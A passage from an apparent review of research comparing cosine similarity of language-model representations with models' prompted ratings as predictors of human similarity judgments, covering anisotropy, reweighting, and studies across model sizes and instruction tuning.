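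The size of the offset also varies between layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages each word's vectors over many contexts and measures how far the words lie from their common centre. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the typical distance is about 0.8 times the length of the offset. At the last layer it is only 0.3 times. To see roughly what this does to a cosine, suppose that two words differ from the centre in directions at right angles to each other and to the offset. If r is the ratio of distance to offset, their cosine is

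1 / (1 + r²).

This gives a cosine of 0.61 for a ratio of 0.8 and 0.92 for a ratio of 0.3. After centring, the cosine would be 0 in both cases. The two words would look much more alike at the last layer only because the offset is relatively larger there, so raw cosines from different layers are not comparable.

How much centring matters depends on the analysis. Holmström and colleagues tested it on a measure that uses only each token's five nearest neighbours, and it changed the result by an average of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schiekiera and colleagues tried to predict hidden-state cosines from other sources, including other models' vectors and the model's own answers. With centring, the average share of variance they could predict rose from 0.50 to 0.59. A shared offset may leave a word's closest neighbours in place while distorting the rest of the similarity table. RSA uses the whole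 table, so centring can improve it more.

Researchers at first treated the cone as a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proposed causes, including the training objective, uneven word frequencies and the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens. It also cites work in which keeping or increasing the anisotropy helps a model. In the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the two model families that best transferred what they had learned in English to other languages were also among the most anisotropic. A narrow cone is therefore not evidence that a model confuses its concepts, though it makes raw cosines hard to interpret.

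### Dimensions that dominate the cosine

Centring removes only what the vectors have in common. Some dimensions have very large values that also vary from word to word, and these dimensions can almost entirely determine the cosine. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) finds these "rogue dimensions" in speech models and cites earlier work that traced much of the anisotropy in text models to them.

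Suppose that the invented vectors for "cat" (3, 2), "rat" (3, 0) and "meow" (0, 2) each have an extra number in front, 20 for "cat" and "meow" and −20 for "rat". The cosine of "cat" and "rat" falls from 0.83 to −0.95, and that of "cat" and "meow" rises from 0.55 to 0.99. Centring the three vectors barely helps, as the cosines are then −0.99 and 0.98. The two original numbers, which carry the meaning, no longer have any noticeable effect on the cosines.

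Real models can be almost as lopsided. In Qwen3-8B, at one layer that Holmström and colleagues examined, two directions out of thousands accounted for 98% of the variance. In OPT-6.7B, an older and mainly English model, the same share took 3,477 directions. Yet random pairs had an average cosine of 0.99 in both models. The average cosine therefore doesn't show whether a few directions dominate, so a careful study needs to check for both a high average cosine and dominant directions.

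Information can lie outside the dominant directions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language. At many of the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a probe that used only the dominant directions did no better than chance, while one that used only the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The experiment tested language, not word meaning, but it shows how information can be easy to recover and still have little influence on a measure that favours high variance.

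One remedy, proposed by Mu and Viswanath for static vectors, is to centre the vectors and then remove the few strongest directions. They found that these directions mostly reflected word frequency, and that removing them improved results on other tasks. However, some of the removed directions may carry meaning, and researchers cannot tell from the vectors alone which ones to keep. Frequency can also distort cosines in another way. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes research in which cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words.

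### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that training may leave the scale of each dimension undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) makes this argument for simple linear models that learn two sets of vectors and predict from the dot products between them. Doubling one dimension in the first set and halving it in the second leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines within each set.

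For example, a model might score how well a word fits a context by taking the dot product of the word's vector with a context vector. If the vectors are (3, 2) for "cat", (3, 0) for "rat" and (0, 2) for "meow", and the context vector is (1, 2), then "cat" scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, "rat" scores 3 and "meow" scores 4. Doubling the second number of each word vector gives (3, 4), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and halving the second number of the context vector gives (1, 1). The scores are still 7, 3 and 4, so the model's behavior is unchanged. But the cosine of "cat" and "rat" drops from 0.83 to 0.60, and that of "cat" and "meow" rises from 0.55 to 0.80. If training favors neither version, there is no reason to prefer one version's cosines as the measure of which word the model treats as closer to "cat".

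*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If training keeps every vector at length 1, dimensions can no longer be stretched freely and the cosines are well defined. Cosines from a text-embedding model trained this way are therefore better justified than cosines from a chat model's hidden states, which can vary in length. It is less clear whether the objection applies to hidden states. Later layers multiply them by learned weights that could undo some stretching, but a language model is far more complicated than the linear models in the proof.

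### Letting human judgments set the weights

If the scale of a dimension is partly an accident of training, a researcher can use human judgments to choose a better one. *Learned reweighting* gives each dimension k a weight wₖ, which says how much that dimension should count. The weighted cosine of two vectors a and b is

cos_w(a, b) = Σ wₖaₖbₖ / [√(Σ wₖaₖ²) × √(Σ wₖbₖ²)],

where the weights are zero or positive. When all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary cosine.

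With weights (1, 4) applied to the original vectors, the numerator for "cat" (3, 2) and "rat" (3, 0) is 1 × 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 0 = 9. The weighted lengths are √(9 + 16) = 5 and √9 = 3, so the cosine is 9/15 = 0.60. For "cat" and "meow" (0, 2), the numerator is 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 and the weighted lengths are 5 and 4, so the cosine is 16/20 = 0.80. "Meow" is now closer to "cat" than "rat" is, as most people in the real triplet study judged. These cosines are the same as in the stretching example because a weight of 4 on a dimension has the same effect as doubling the values on that dimension.

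Researchers find the weights by regression. *Words Are All You Need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) did this for similarity judgments about images, sound recordings and videos, using vectors from many models, including language models that had processed people's captions. For each pair of items, the method multiplies the two vectors number by number, then uses *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, to find the weights on these products that best predict the human rating. The result is a weighted dot product rather than a weighted cosine, because the method doesn't divide by the weighted lengths and allows negative weights.

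Reweighting often improved the match with people's judgments for vectors from captions, but for many of the other vectors it didn't consistently help and sometimes made the match worse. Marjieh and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because it was unstable and risked *overfitting*, which means learning chance patterns in the training data that don't hold for new items. In their image data, for example, each set had 7,140 pairs but only 120 pictures, while an embedding can have a thousand or more dimensions, each with its own weight.

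A good test must therefore use new items as well as new pairs. If "cat and rat" is in the training data and "cat and dog" is in the test, the weights may already suit "cat". Marjieh and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights on some items and testing them on others. Shuffling the human ratings and fitting again, as Tikhomirova and Wulff did with their probes, shows what score the procedure could reach with no real relationship between the ratings and the representations. Fitting weights to simple static vectors would also help, because if the weighted vectors matched human ratings just as well, the result would be little evidence about the language model in particular.

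A fitted measure that passes such tests depends on both the model and the human judgments. In the invented example, if the first weight stays at 1, any second weight above 2.25 puts "meow" closer to "cat" than "rat" is. That weight comes from the human judgment, but no set of weights could have produced the human answer if the vectors had no dimension linking "cat" with "meow". Success on new words is therefore good evidence that the vectors contain the information people use, in a form that a simple formula can extract.

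It isn't evidence that the model itself gives the information that much weight. Tikhomirova and Wulff similarly note that a probe can easily recover a feature from a vector even if the model doesn't reliably use that feature when it generates text. An unweighted cosine uses no human judgments, but it isn't neutral, because it depends on whatever scales training happened to produce.

Using human ratings to reweight vectors matters most when a study compares the vectors with a model's answers. The reweighted vectors contain information from those ratings that a model answering without examples doesn't receive. If the vectors then agree better with people, that information may explain the difference. A fairer comparison would also report the unweighted cosine, or use the same ratings to adjust the model's answers.

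## Which measure agrees better with people's ratings of word pairs?

Large chat models' ratings of word pairs usually agree better with people's ratings than cosines do. In most studies that compare the two, however, the ratings and the cosines come from different models, so the closer agreement may reflect a better model, a better procedure or both.

### Dutch word pairs

The most direct recent comparison is *Multi-SimLex for Dutch* (Brans and Bloem, 2026), in which 100 native speakers rated the similarity of 1,888 word pairs from 0 to 6. Brans and Bloem then evaluated 18 models, using cosine similarity and Dutch prompts that asked for a similarity judgment. The table gives the main correlations with the human ratings.

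| Model | Procedure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompted rating | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted rating | 0.753 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted rating | 0.722 |
| FastText | Cosine | 0.485 |
| BERTje | Cosine | 0.468 |
| mBERT | Cosine | 0.208 |
| XLM-R | Cosine | 0.186 |

The averaged human ratings had a reliability of 0.82, so even a perfect measure would correlate with them at only about √0.82, or 0.91. GPT-4's correlation is well below that but slightly above 0.73, the correlation between the Dutch ratings and the English ratings of the corresponding pairs. A Dutch word and its English translation can differ in meaning, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that GPT-4 judges similarity better than English speakers do.

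### A fair comparison needs one model

The best prompted rating, from GPT-4, beats the best cosine, from FastText, by 0.276. The two models have very little in common, so the gap could come from the change of model, the change of method, or both. Neither model can be tested both ways, because FastText cannot answer questions and OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4's hidden states. If cosines between GPT-4's own vectors scored 0.70, the change of model would account for 0.215 of the gap, and prompting instead of using cosines would account for only 0.061. If they scored 0.50, nearly all of the gap would come from prompting.

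The choice of model can make a large difference even when the measure is always cosine. BERTje and mBERT are both BERT-type models, but BERTje was trained only on Dutch and mBERT on many languages. BERTje leads mBERT by 0.260, almost as much as GPT-4 leads FastText.

Brans (2025), in a master's thesis also titled *Multi-SimLex for Dutch*, suggests that GPT-4's score reflects "dynamic reasoning". The thesis recommends using cosines for small specialised models and prompts for large generative ones. This is sensible for getting the best available score from each model, but a study that follows this advice can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model, because the two always change together.

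In a fair comparison, researchers would take both measures from the same model and score them against the same human judgments of the same word pairs. They should also put similar effort into each measure, because a badly chosen input can make cosines perform much worse than they could, as Ranjan's tests showed. Ideally, they would use one set of words to choose the layer, the context and the wording of the question, then compare the measures on new words.

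Few studies meet the basic requirement of taking both the prompted answers and the internal representations from the same model. Suresh and colleagues did this with GPT-3 and found that its verified features were closer to human similarity than its hidden units were. Linhardt and colleagues did it with 32 publicly available models, but used triplets instead of pair ratings. In all the comparisons below, the prompted answers and the cosines come from different models.

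### Mammals, birds and vehicles

Han and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to rate the similarity of concept pairs within each Leuven category, using the original human study's 0 to 20 scale. They also took cosines from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. For mammals, birds and vehicles, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.6 and GPT-3.5's at more than 0.4, while the cosines did relatively poorly. Han and colleagues note that the cosines come from a different model than the ratings, and call them only a "noisy indication" of what internal representations could achieve.

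The two models also received different information. The rating prompt named the category, told the chat model that it was an expert on it and asked it to keep the members' properties in mind. The embedding model received only the name of each concept. The list of birds includes "duck", "swallow" and "turkey", which all have other common meanings, and the embedding model had no indication of which meaning was intended. Some of the gap may therefore come from ambiguous words rather than a weakness of cosine similarity.

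The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is easier to interpret because both models answered the same question. Han and colleagues could use token probabilities to get finer scores for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's ratings still agreed less with people's, so the choice of model clearly mattered even among prompted ratings.

### Close and distant relations

Agreement with people also depends on which word pairs a test includes. If a test mixes near-synonyms with unrelated words, a measure can score well even if it makes fine distinctions poorly, as could happen with the mix of tools and reptiles. De Deyne (2024) therefore tested GPT-4 separately on close and distant relations in *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*.

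He used groups of three words, from which people had chosen the most related pair. The words in a group either belonged to one category, such as fruit or emotions, or were random, such as "hyena", "radish" and "somersault". Forty people had judged each type of group, and they agreed with one another surprisingly well even about the random words.

GPT-4 rated the relatedness of every pair in a triad from 0 to 20, after writing out its reasoning. De Deyne combined its ratings over all six orders of the words, then divided each pair's rating by the triad's total. For example, ratings of 12, 5 and 3 would become 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. He correlated these proportions with the share of people who chose each pair. In a second test, GPT-4 saw only one pair at a time. The table also includes earlier studies' word2vec results on the same triads and the results of a network built from human word associations.

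| Words in the triad | word2vec | GPT-4, whole triad | GPT-4, single pairs | Association network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, same category | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Concrete, same category | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

GPT-4 captures both close and distant relations, and its lead over word2vec is largest for the random words. Seeing the third word made little difference overall. But GPT-4 is less reliable on fine distinctions in other tests. De Deyne notes that in the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was as low as 0.38 for some categories.

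Word2vec's lower scores may be due more to what its vectors contain than to the use of cosine. De Deyne cites earlier work in which adding features from an image-recognition network raised the score for concrete words from 0.64 to 0.75, and adding information about emotions raised the score for abstract words from 0.62 to 0.74. These additions closed most of the gap with GPT-4 without prompting a model. The association network, which comes from people's responses and not from a language model, also did about as well as GPT-4 on words from the same category. This shows that similarities computed from stored relations can predict human choices as well as prompted ratings do.

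A later study, *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025), compared static vectors with three chat models on the same triads and found no general advantage for prompting. On the triads from a single category, GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as the static vectors, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 were significantly less accurate than the best static vectors. Both also did worse than static vectors on the random words.

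The static vectors in this study included versions of FastText and GloVe trained on hundreds of billions of words of web text. The chat models answered without examples or written reasoning, so they had less help than De Deyne gave GPT-4. Song and colleagues also used a different scoring method, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the most popular human choice. For "fear", "guest" and "price", 42.5% of people paired "fear" with "price", so a model that chose either of the other pairs scored nothing, although most people had chosen one of those two. Any of these differences could have changed the result, so we can't tell from either study whether asking models for judgments or reading their internal representations works better on these triads.

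### Asking for similarity instead of relatedness

A prompt can specify which kind of likeness the researcher means, which is an advantage regardless of the model's size. De Deyne asked GPT-4 to rate word pairs under two sets of instructions. The instructions for relatedness gave "dog" and "bone" an example rating of 13 out of 20, while those for similarity gave the same pair a 2. Two fixed vectors have only one cosine, so the same value has to be used for both relatedness and similarity.

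GPT-4 responded only modestly to the change. Although people had judged the triads by relatedness, GPT-4's similarity ratings predicted their choices nearly as well as its relatedness ratings did. The correlations for similarity and relatedness, respectively, were 0.79 and 0.81 for abstract words, 0.77 and 0.74 for concrete words, and 0.80 and 0.85 for random words. When De Deyne used both sets of ratings together, relatedness explained more of the human choices for random words, and similarity explained more for concrete words. This suggests that GPT-4 distinguishes the two to some extent, though the ratings have much in common.

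SimLex-999 is a harder test of whether a measure separates similarity from relatedness, because nearly all its word pairs are associated. *Prompting Instruction-tuned LLMs for Semantic Similarity Values* (Snelder, Huang and Bloem, 2026) reports results for several models prompted with its English, Dutch and Mandarin Chinese versions. Even with a clear instruction, the models had trouble separating the two. Static and contextual vectors had the same trouble in earlier research.

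Snelder and colleagues also found that asking about each pair separately gave better correlations than the alternatives. This may be because the model adjusts later ratings to fit earlier ones when a prompt contains many pairs. A study that puts many pairs into one prompt to save money may underestimate how well a model's ratings can match people's.

The best model in the comparison was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A researcher could therefore calculate cosines from its hidden states and compare them with its own ratings of the same SimLex-999 pairs, which is not possible with GPT-4.

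### Does the human yardstick favour ratings?

In many of these studies, the human data are ratings that people gave after reading instructions and deciding what the numbers on the scale mean. A model that receives the same instructions may agree with these ratings partly because it handles the task in a similar way. For example, if the instructions define similarity as synonymy, both people and the model may give "hot" and "cold" a low rating. A cosine is computed without these instructions, and it can be high for opposites because words that occur in similar contexts can have similar vectors.

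This is a strength of prompting for a researcher who wants to predict human ratings. The source of the advantage matters more when the ratings are supposed to reveal how people organise concepts in general, because a model could agree better with the ratings by imitating the rating task, without organising concepts more as people do.

A shared format doesn't guarantee better agreement, though, as GPT-3's poor pair ratings and a broader study of sentences show. In *MUSTS*, Ranasinghe, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2025) assembled human similarity ratings of sentence pairs in 13 languages. They prompted two chat models in four ways each and calculated cosines from six text-embedding models built on language models. In nine of the ten languages with a moderate or large amount of text, the best cosines agreed better with people than the best prompted ratings did. In English, the correlations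 were 0.863 for cosines and 0.801 for prompts. Japanese was the exception, with 0.792 for cosines and 0.827 for prompts.

Model size cannot easily explain this result. Both chat models had about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One of the embedding models, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, had about 7 billion and still reached 0.816 in English. But text-embedding models are trained specifically to give similar texts similar vectors, and the two chat models were not. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

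Elicited similarity ratings can also predict other human judgments. Han and colleagues put GPT-3.5's ratings into a formula from psychology that estimates how convincing people find an inference, such as inferring that lions have a property because cats have it. The formula combines how similar the known animals are to the animal in question with how well they represent the whole category. For inferences about one particular kind of animal or vehicle, it predicted people's judgments better than GPT-3.5's direct answers did on four of six sets and worse on none. GPT-3.5's ratings contained useful information that the model did not fully use in its own inferences. Han and colleagues did not try the formula with cosines, so the result doesn't show that ratings are better than cosines for this purpose.

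### Word associations

Models can also be compared with people's free associations, which don't involve rating similarity. Song and colleagues used these associations to test the same static vectors and chat models. In the easiest task, each model received a cue, such as "accept", and three possible responses, such as "receive", "love" and "souls", and had to pick the response that people gave most often. Static vectors and chat models both frequently scored 80% or more, compared with 33% for guessing.

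The chat models did better when they had no options to choose from. They also did better at finding a word from five cues, such as "air" from "plane", "fresh", "water", "breathe" and "force". For the vector models, Song and colleagues averaged the five cues' vectors and looked for the words nearest to the average. The chat models found the right word on the first attempt more than 25% of the time, more often than any vector model.

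However, a chat model wrote a list of 30 words, while the vectors were used to rank 101,607 words, and the right word had to come at the top. Writing down a word that comes to mind is also close to what the human participants did, so the format may have favoured the chat models again, even without a rating scale. Cosine is also at a disadvantage because it is the same in both directions, while association often isn't. For example, "stork" may make people think of "baby" much more often than "baby" makes them think of "stork".

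Song and colleagues acknowledge that using cosines for some models and prompts for others makes direct comparison difficult. They took vectors from only the last layers of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and these mostly did worse than the static vectors. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last layer is a poor source of word features, which suggests that these models could have done better with vectors from earlier layers. The results support the narrow conclusion that prompted chat models are good at producing the words that people associate with a cue, but have no consistent advantage when choosing among a few given words or pairs.

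### Semantic priming

Semantic priming is even less like a rating, because people don't have to think about how similar two words are. In a typical experiment, they see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. They recognise "cat" faster after "dog" than after "table", and the difference in time shows how much more the related word helped.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models*, Rojewska (2026) tried to predict the size of the semantic priming effect for each of 1,000 English and 1,000 Polish word pairs. Cosines from FastText vectors trained on film and television subtitles were the best single predictor in both languages, followed by cosines from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the words in each pair were associated and how many features they shared, but neither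 rating was an adequate predictor in either language.

FastText is the simplest model in this comparison, so its lead over GPT-4o-mini is hard to attribute to greater model capability. The result is therefore more informative about the two procedures than another win for GPT-4 would be. Rojewska also cites a peer-reviewed 2017 study by Mandera and colleagues, in which cosines from static vectors improved predictions of how fast people recognise words and read them aloud. That study predates chat models, so it did not compare cosines with prompted ratings.

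The evidence against ratings is weaker because it comes from one student thesis and one small chat model. The project that collected the response times had also used the same subtitle-based FastText vectors to match word pairs across languages. This influenced which pairs were in the test, so FastText's lead over the other measures is harder to interpret.

If the result holds up, one explanation is that priming and rating depend on different mental processes. Psychologists regard priming as mostly automatic when the second word follows within about 300 milliseconds, whereas a person who rates a pair has time to think about it. Human ratings of the same word pairs could test this explanation. If they also predicted the priming response times poorly, GPT-4o-mini's failure to predict them would be little evidence of how closely its ratings resemble people's.

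## Do model size and instruction tuning change which measure agrees better?

Linhardt and colleagues took both measures from the same models and found that in small language models, cosines between the model's vectors agree with people's judgments much better than the model's answers do. The gap narrows as models grow, and by about 7 billion parameters it has mostly disappeared. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, greatly affects a model's answers, but it is harder to establish whether it also changes how the model represents concepts.

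### Word triplets with 32 models

The study uses the three-terms dataset, which contains 10,107 triplets of one anchor word and two target words. For each of 2,555 triplets, at least 17 people judged which target was closer in meaning to the anchor. Linhardt and colleagues excluded 16 ties, leaving 2,539 triplets. Many of these are hard for static word vectors, because the dataset's creators deliberately included triplets on which 14 sets of such vectors disagreed. People and models both received the items as words, which avoids the mismatch between photographs and names in studies that use THINGS.

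The 32 models have between 270 million and 9 billion parameters, and 15 of them are instruction-tuned while the other 17 are only pretrained. To score the vectors, the researchers gave each model every word separately, centred the vectors at each layer and counted the target with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor as the model's choice. To score the answers, they asked the tuned models which target was closer in meaning to the anchor.

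They also shuffled the two targets and averaged over three runs. The first target in the dataset is the human choice in 70% of the triplets, so without shuffling, a model that always named the first word would have scored 0.70.

The table gives the share of triplets on which each measure matched the human majority, for the 11 tuned models that could do the task, listed from smallest to largest. Each vector score comes from the model's best layer. The study did not include a pretrained version of Phi-3.5-mini.

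| Model | Vectors, pretrained | Vectors, tuned | Answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
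| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The tuned models' vectors score between 0.77 and 0.82 for agreement with human judgment at every model size, while their answers score between 0.44 and 0.83. The pattern is clearest in the Qwen family, where the vectors stay at about 0.79 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and the answers rise from 0.44 to 0.79. A researcher who tested only the smallest Qwen model would therefore conclude that cosines are far closer to human judgment, even though the difference disappears in the largest.

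An individual person agrees with the majority on 0.82 of the triplets on average, so the best vectors and the best answers both match the majority about as often as a typical person does. A measure can score higher than this, up to 1 if it always picks the majority's choice. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which are people's ratings of how strongly they experience concepts through their senses and actions, scored 0.74, lower than even the smallest tuned models' vectors.

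### When a model cannot do the task

When asked, the two smallest models in the table did no better than guessing, which would score about 0.50. Their vectors still matched the human choice four times out of five. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that small models may contain more knowledge than questions can extract. To answer, a model has to read the instruction, compare both targets with the anchor and output one, and it can fail at any of these steps even if its vectors for the three words are good. The smaller Qwen models, for example, were strongly influenced by which target came first in the question.

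A model can also score low because its replies are in the wrong format. Linhardt and colleagues counted a reply as valid only if it consisted of one of the two targets, ignoring special characters and capitalization. The four tuned OpenELM models almost never gave a valid reply, so they scored 0.00, although their vectors scored between 0.77 and 0.81. The highest vector score for any pretrained model, 0.82, also came from an OpenELM model, with only 450 million parameters. The 0.00 scores therefore show that the tuned models don't follow the format, and are not evidence about their concepts.

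Invalid replies explain much less of the gap in the other small models. Only 4% of Qwen-2.5-0.5B's replies were invalid, and leaving them out would raise its score from 0.44 to about 0.46.

However, the low rate of invalid replies depended on careful prompt wording. When the prompt contained only the question shown to the human participants, most models scored close to zero because their replies didn't fit the required format. Adding an instruction to answer with exactly one of the two words fixed this for every model except Phi-3.5-mini, which also needed to be told not to repeat the anchor or write a full sentence. The elicited score therefore partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the two targets, instead of reading its reply, would remove this problem and give even the OpenELM models a meaningful score.

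### Layers, disagreement and the cat

No single layer gives the best vectors in every model. In OpenELM-1.1B, agreement with people rises almost steadily until the last third of the layers. In the pretrained Gemma2-2B, it has two peaks, which instruction tuning largely flattens. Across the models, agreement tends to increase until the fairly late layers, even though the input is a single word with no sentence to interpret.

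Linhardt and colleagues took vectors from three places in each layer: the output of the attention mechanism, the output of the feed-forward part (which processes each token separately), and the *residual stream*, a running total to which both outputs are added. The residual stream often gave the best score, and its scores changed most smoothly from layer to layer, while those of the attention outputs fluctuated most. When another vector scored higher than the residual stream, it was usually one particular attention output.

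The vectors are much worse at showing how clear a choice is. If 15 of 20 people choose "meow" over "rat", the agreement score is (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5. The researchers compared this score with how strongly the vectors favour one target. To measure that, they took the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the anchor to each target, divided the smaller distance by the larger, and subtracted the result from 1. In the invented example from the first section, "rat" is at a distance of 0.17 from "cat" and "meow" at 0.45, which gives 1 − 0.17 / 0.45 = 0.62, a fairly strong preference.

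The vectors did not capture human disagreement well. Their preferences should have been strong where people agree and weak where people are divided, but the correlation between preference strength and human agreement was below 0.4, so the preferences accounted for less than 16% of the variance in agreement. Larger models did no better. A cosine can therefore predict well which word people will choose without accurately predicting how many of them will choose it.

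The cat, rat and meow triplet comes from a list of cases in which people largely agreed on one option and every pretrained model's vectors favored the other. People matched "dryer" with "lint" and "surfboard" with "pier", while the models' vectors matched them with "dishwasher" and "toothbrush". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association and models more often by type, but they warn that a few examples can't establish this.

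Some of the other cases on the list look like matches of spelling or word form. The vectors put "jam" closer to "jump" than to "blackberry", and in the tuned models "train" was closer to "training" than to "railroad". A model given a word without context has little else to go on, so its vectors may reflect spelling more than they would if the word were in a sentence. The paper does not list the models' prompted answers to the cat triplet, so it gives no evidence that any one model answers "meow" while its vectors put "cat" closer to "rat".

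### Do the vectors set a limit on the answers?

Because behavioural agreement rises to about the level of representational agreement but barely exceeds it, Linhardt and colleagues raise the possibility that representational agreement is "an approximate upper bound" on behavioural agreement. This is plausible because a model can only answer from information it has. If the bound holds, a researcher could calculate cosines for a model and know roughly how human-like its answers could become with better prompts or training.

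The data don't show that the accuracy of a model's vectors limits the accuracy of its answers. In Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, the answers score 0.01 higher than the vectors. That difference is only about 25 triplets and could easily be chance, but the scoring method favours the vectors. Each vector score is the highest from all the places the researchers measured in the model, and they chose that place using the same triplets they used for the reported score. With 2,539 triplets, a score near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.008. If a model had 90 such places, all with a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.82 on average. Real layers make many of the same errors, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it could still hide a small advantage for the answers.

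The answers had no such advantage, because the main results use one prompt and count invalid replies as wrong. About 3% of Gemma2-9B's replies were invalid. Its valid replies had an accuracy of about 0.86, compared with 0.82 for its vectors, though the excluded triplets may have been harder than average.

The study's appendix contains a clearer exception. Linhardt and colleagues also tested two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the vectors scored 0.71 and the answers 0.80. They speculate that such a model needs easily readable vectors less, because it can work out the relations between words over many written steps. They also note that both models are built on versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which could have affected the vectors. This second explanation fits the numbers well. The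 answers are about as good as those of the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 0.79, so the gap comes from worse vectors rather than unusually good answers.

There was never a strong reason to expect a strict limit. The cosine comes from words that the model processed one at a time, while the answer comes from a prompt that contains all three words, so the model can use "rat" and "meow" as context for "cat". The cosine is also only one formula, and it can miss information present in the vectors.

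Other ways of reading the internals may give better agreement. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* identifies the units in a model responsible for a concept such as "cat", then compares their activity patterns. It reports that the resulting similarities match human ones about as well as people match one another. The human data differ from the three-terms dataset, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the result suggests that a model's internals contain more information about similarity than its best cosine captures.

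The study, which Linhardt and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, shows only that in ordinary chat models of up to 9 billion parameters, the answers agree at best about as well as the cosines. The leading chat models are now far larger than any they tested. We don't know whether the answers agree better than the cosines in those models, because outsiders can't extract vectors from most of them.

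### Instruction tuning in 77 models

Studdiford and colleagues provide a better test of what makes models' answers agree with people's, because they used many more models. They asked 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, which of two items was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 such questions about 128 objects from THINGS, about 3% of the possible questions. The researchers used ordinal embedding to fit a behavioural embedding to the answers, then compared it with the human THINGS space using Procrustes R². They call the result representational alignment, but it is based on elicited judgments.

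Tuned models agreed with people significantly better than models that were only pretrained. The difference is often dramatic between two versions of the same model:

| Model | R² before tuning | R² after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
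| Falcon-7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

Among the Gemma-3 models, instruction tuning did not raise the score of the 270-million-parameter model but roughly tripled the scores of the other three. Among those three, scores barely rose from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Without tuning, even the largest model scored only 0.143. This fits the results from Linhardt and colleagues, in which the smallest models answered poorly and answers improved quickly over the next few billion parameters.

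Models differ in many ways, so Studdiford and colleagues put all the factors into one regression that also allowed for differences between model families. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13 on a scale where the best model scored 0.49. The number of parameters correlated with agreement at 0.45 on its own, but had no significant effect once the regression included the other factors. The width of the model's vectors, the width of its feed-forward layers, and the length of text it can process all had significant effects.

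A small model would not necessarily do as well as a big one. Wide layers are a large part of what makes a model big, so the regression may have attributed some of the effect of size to width. Studdiford and colleagues checked for overlap between the factors and found it low to moderate. They also caution that their evidence is correlational, and that establishing causes would require training models while varying one factor at a time.

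Tuning was again a strong predictor when the researchers tested a very different set of concepts, 213 emotion words such as "dread" and "love". Its coefficient was 0.235, and the effect remained when they repeated the analysis on random subsets of 50 models.

Instruction tuning usually has several stages, and a few developers publish the model after each one. The model learns first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check. OLMo 13B, a fully open model, rose from 0.299 before tuning to 0.392, 0.406 and 0.414 after the three stages, so most of the gain came from the first. OLMo 7B rose from 0.179 to 0.347 and 0.357 after the first two stages, then fell to 0.241 after the last.

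The Llama scores in this comparison appear to fall from 0.358 for the pretrained model to 0.301 after the first stage, but this is probably due to a labelling error and not evidence that learning from example answers makes agreement worse. The study's full ranking gives the 0.358 score to Tulu-3-8B, a Llama model that has already been tuned.

General ability doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. Some open models agreed with people better on the task than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower scores on standard tests. FastText's static vectors also did notably well, though they come from a far simpler system than any of the language models. The comparison with FastText changes both the model and the measure, but it shows that this level of agreement with the human space doesn't require a large model.

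### Better concepts or better answers?

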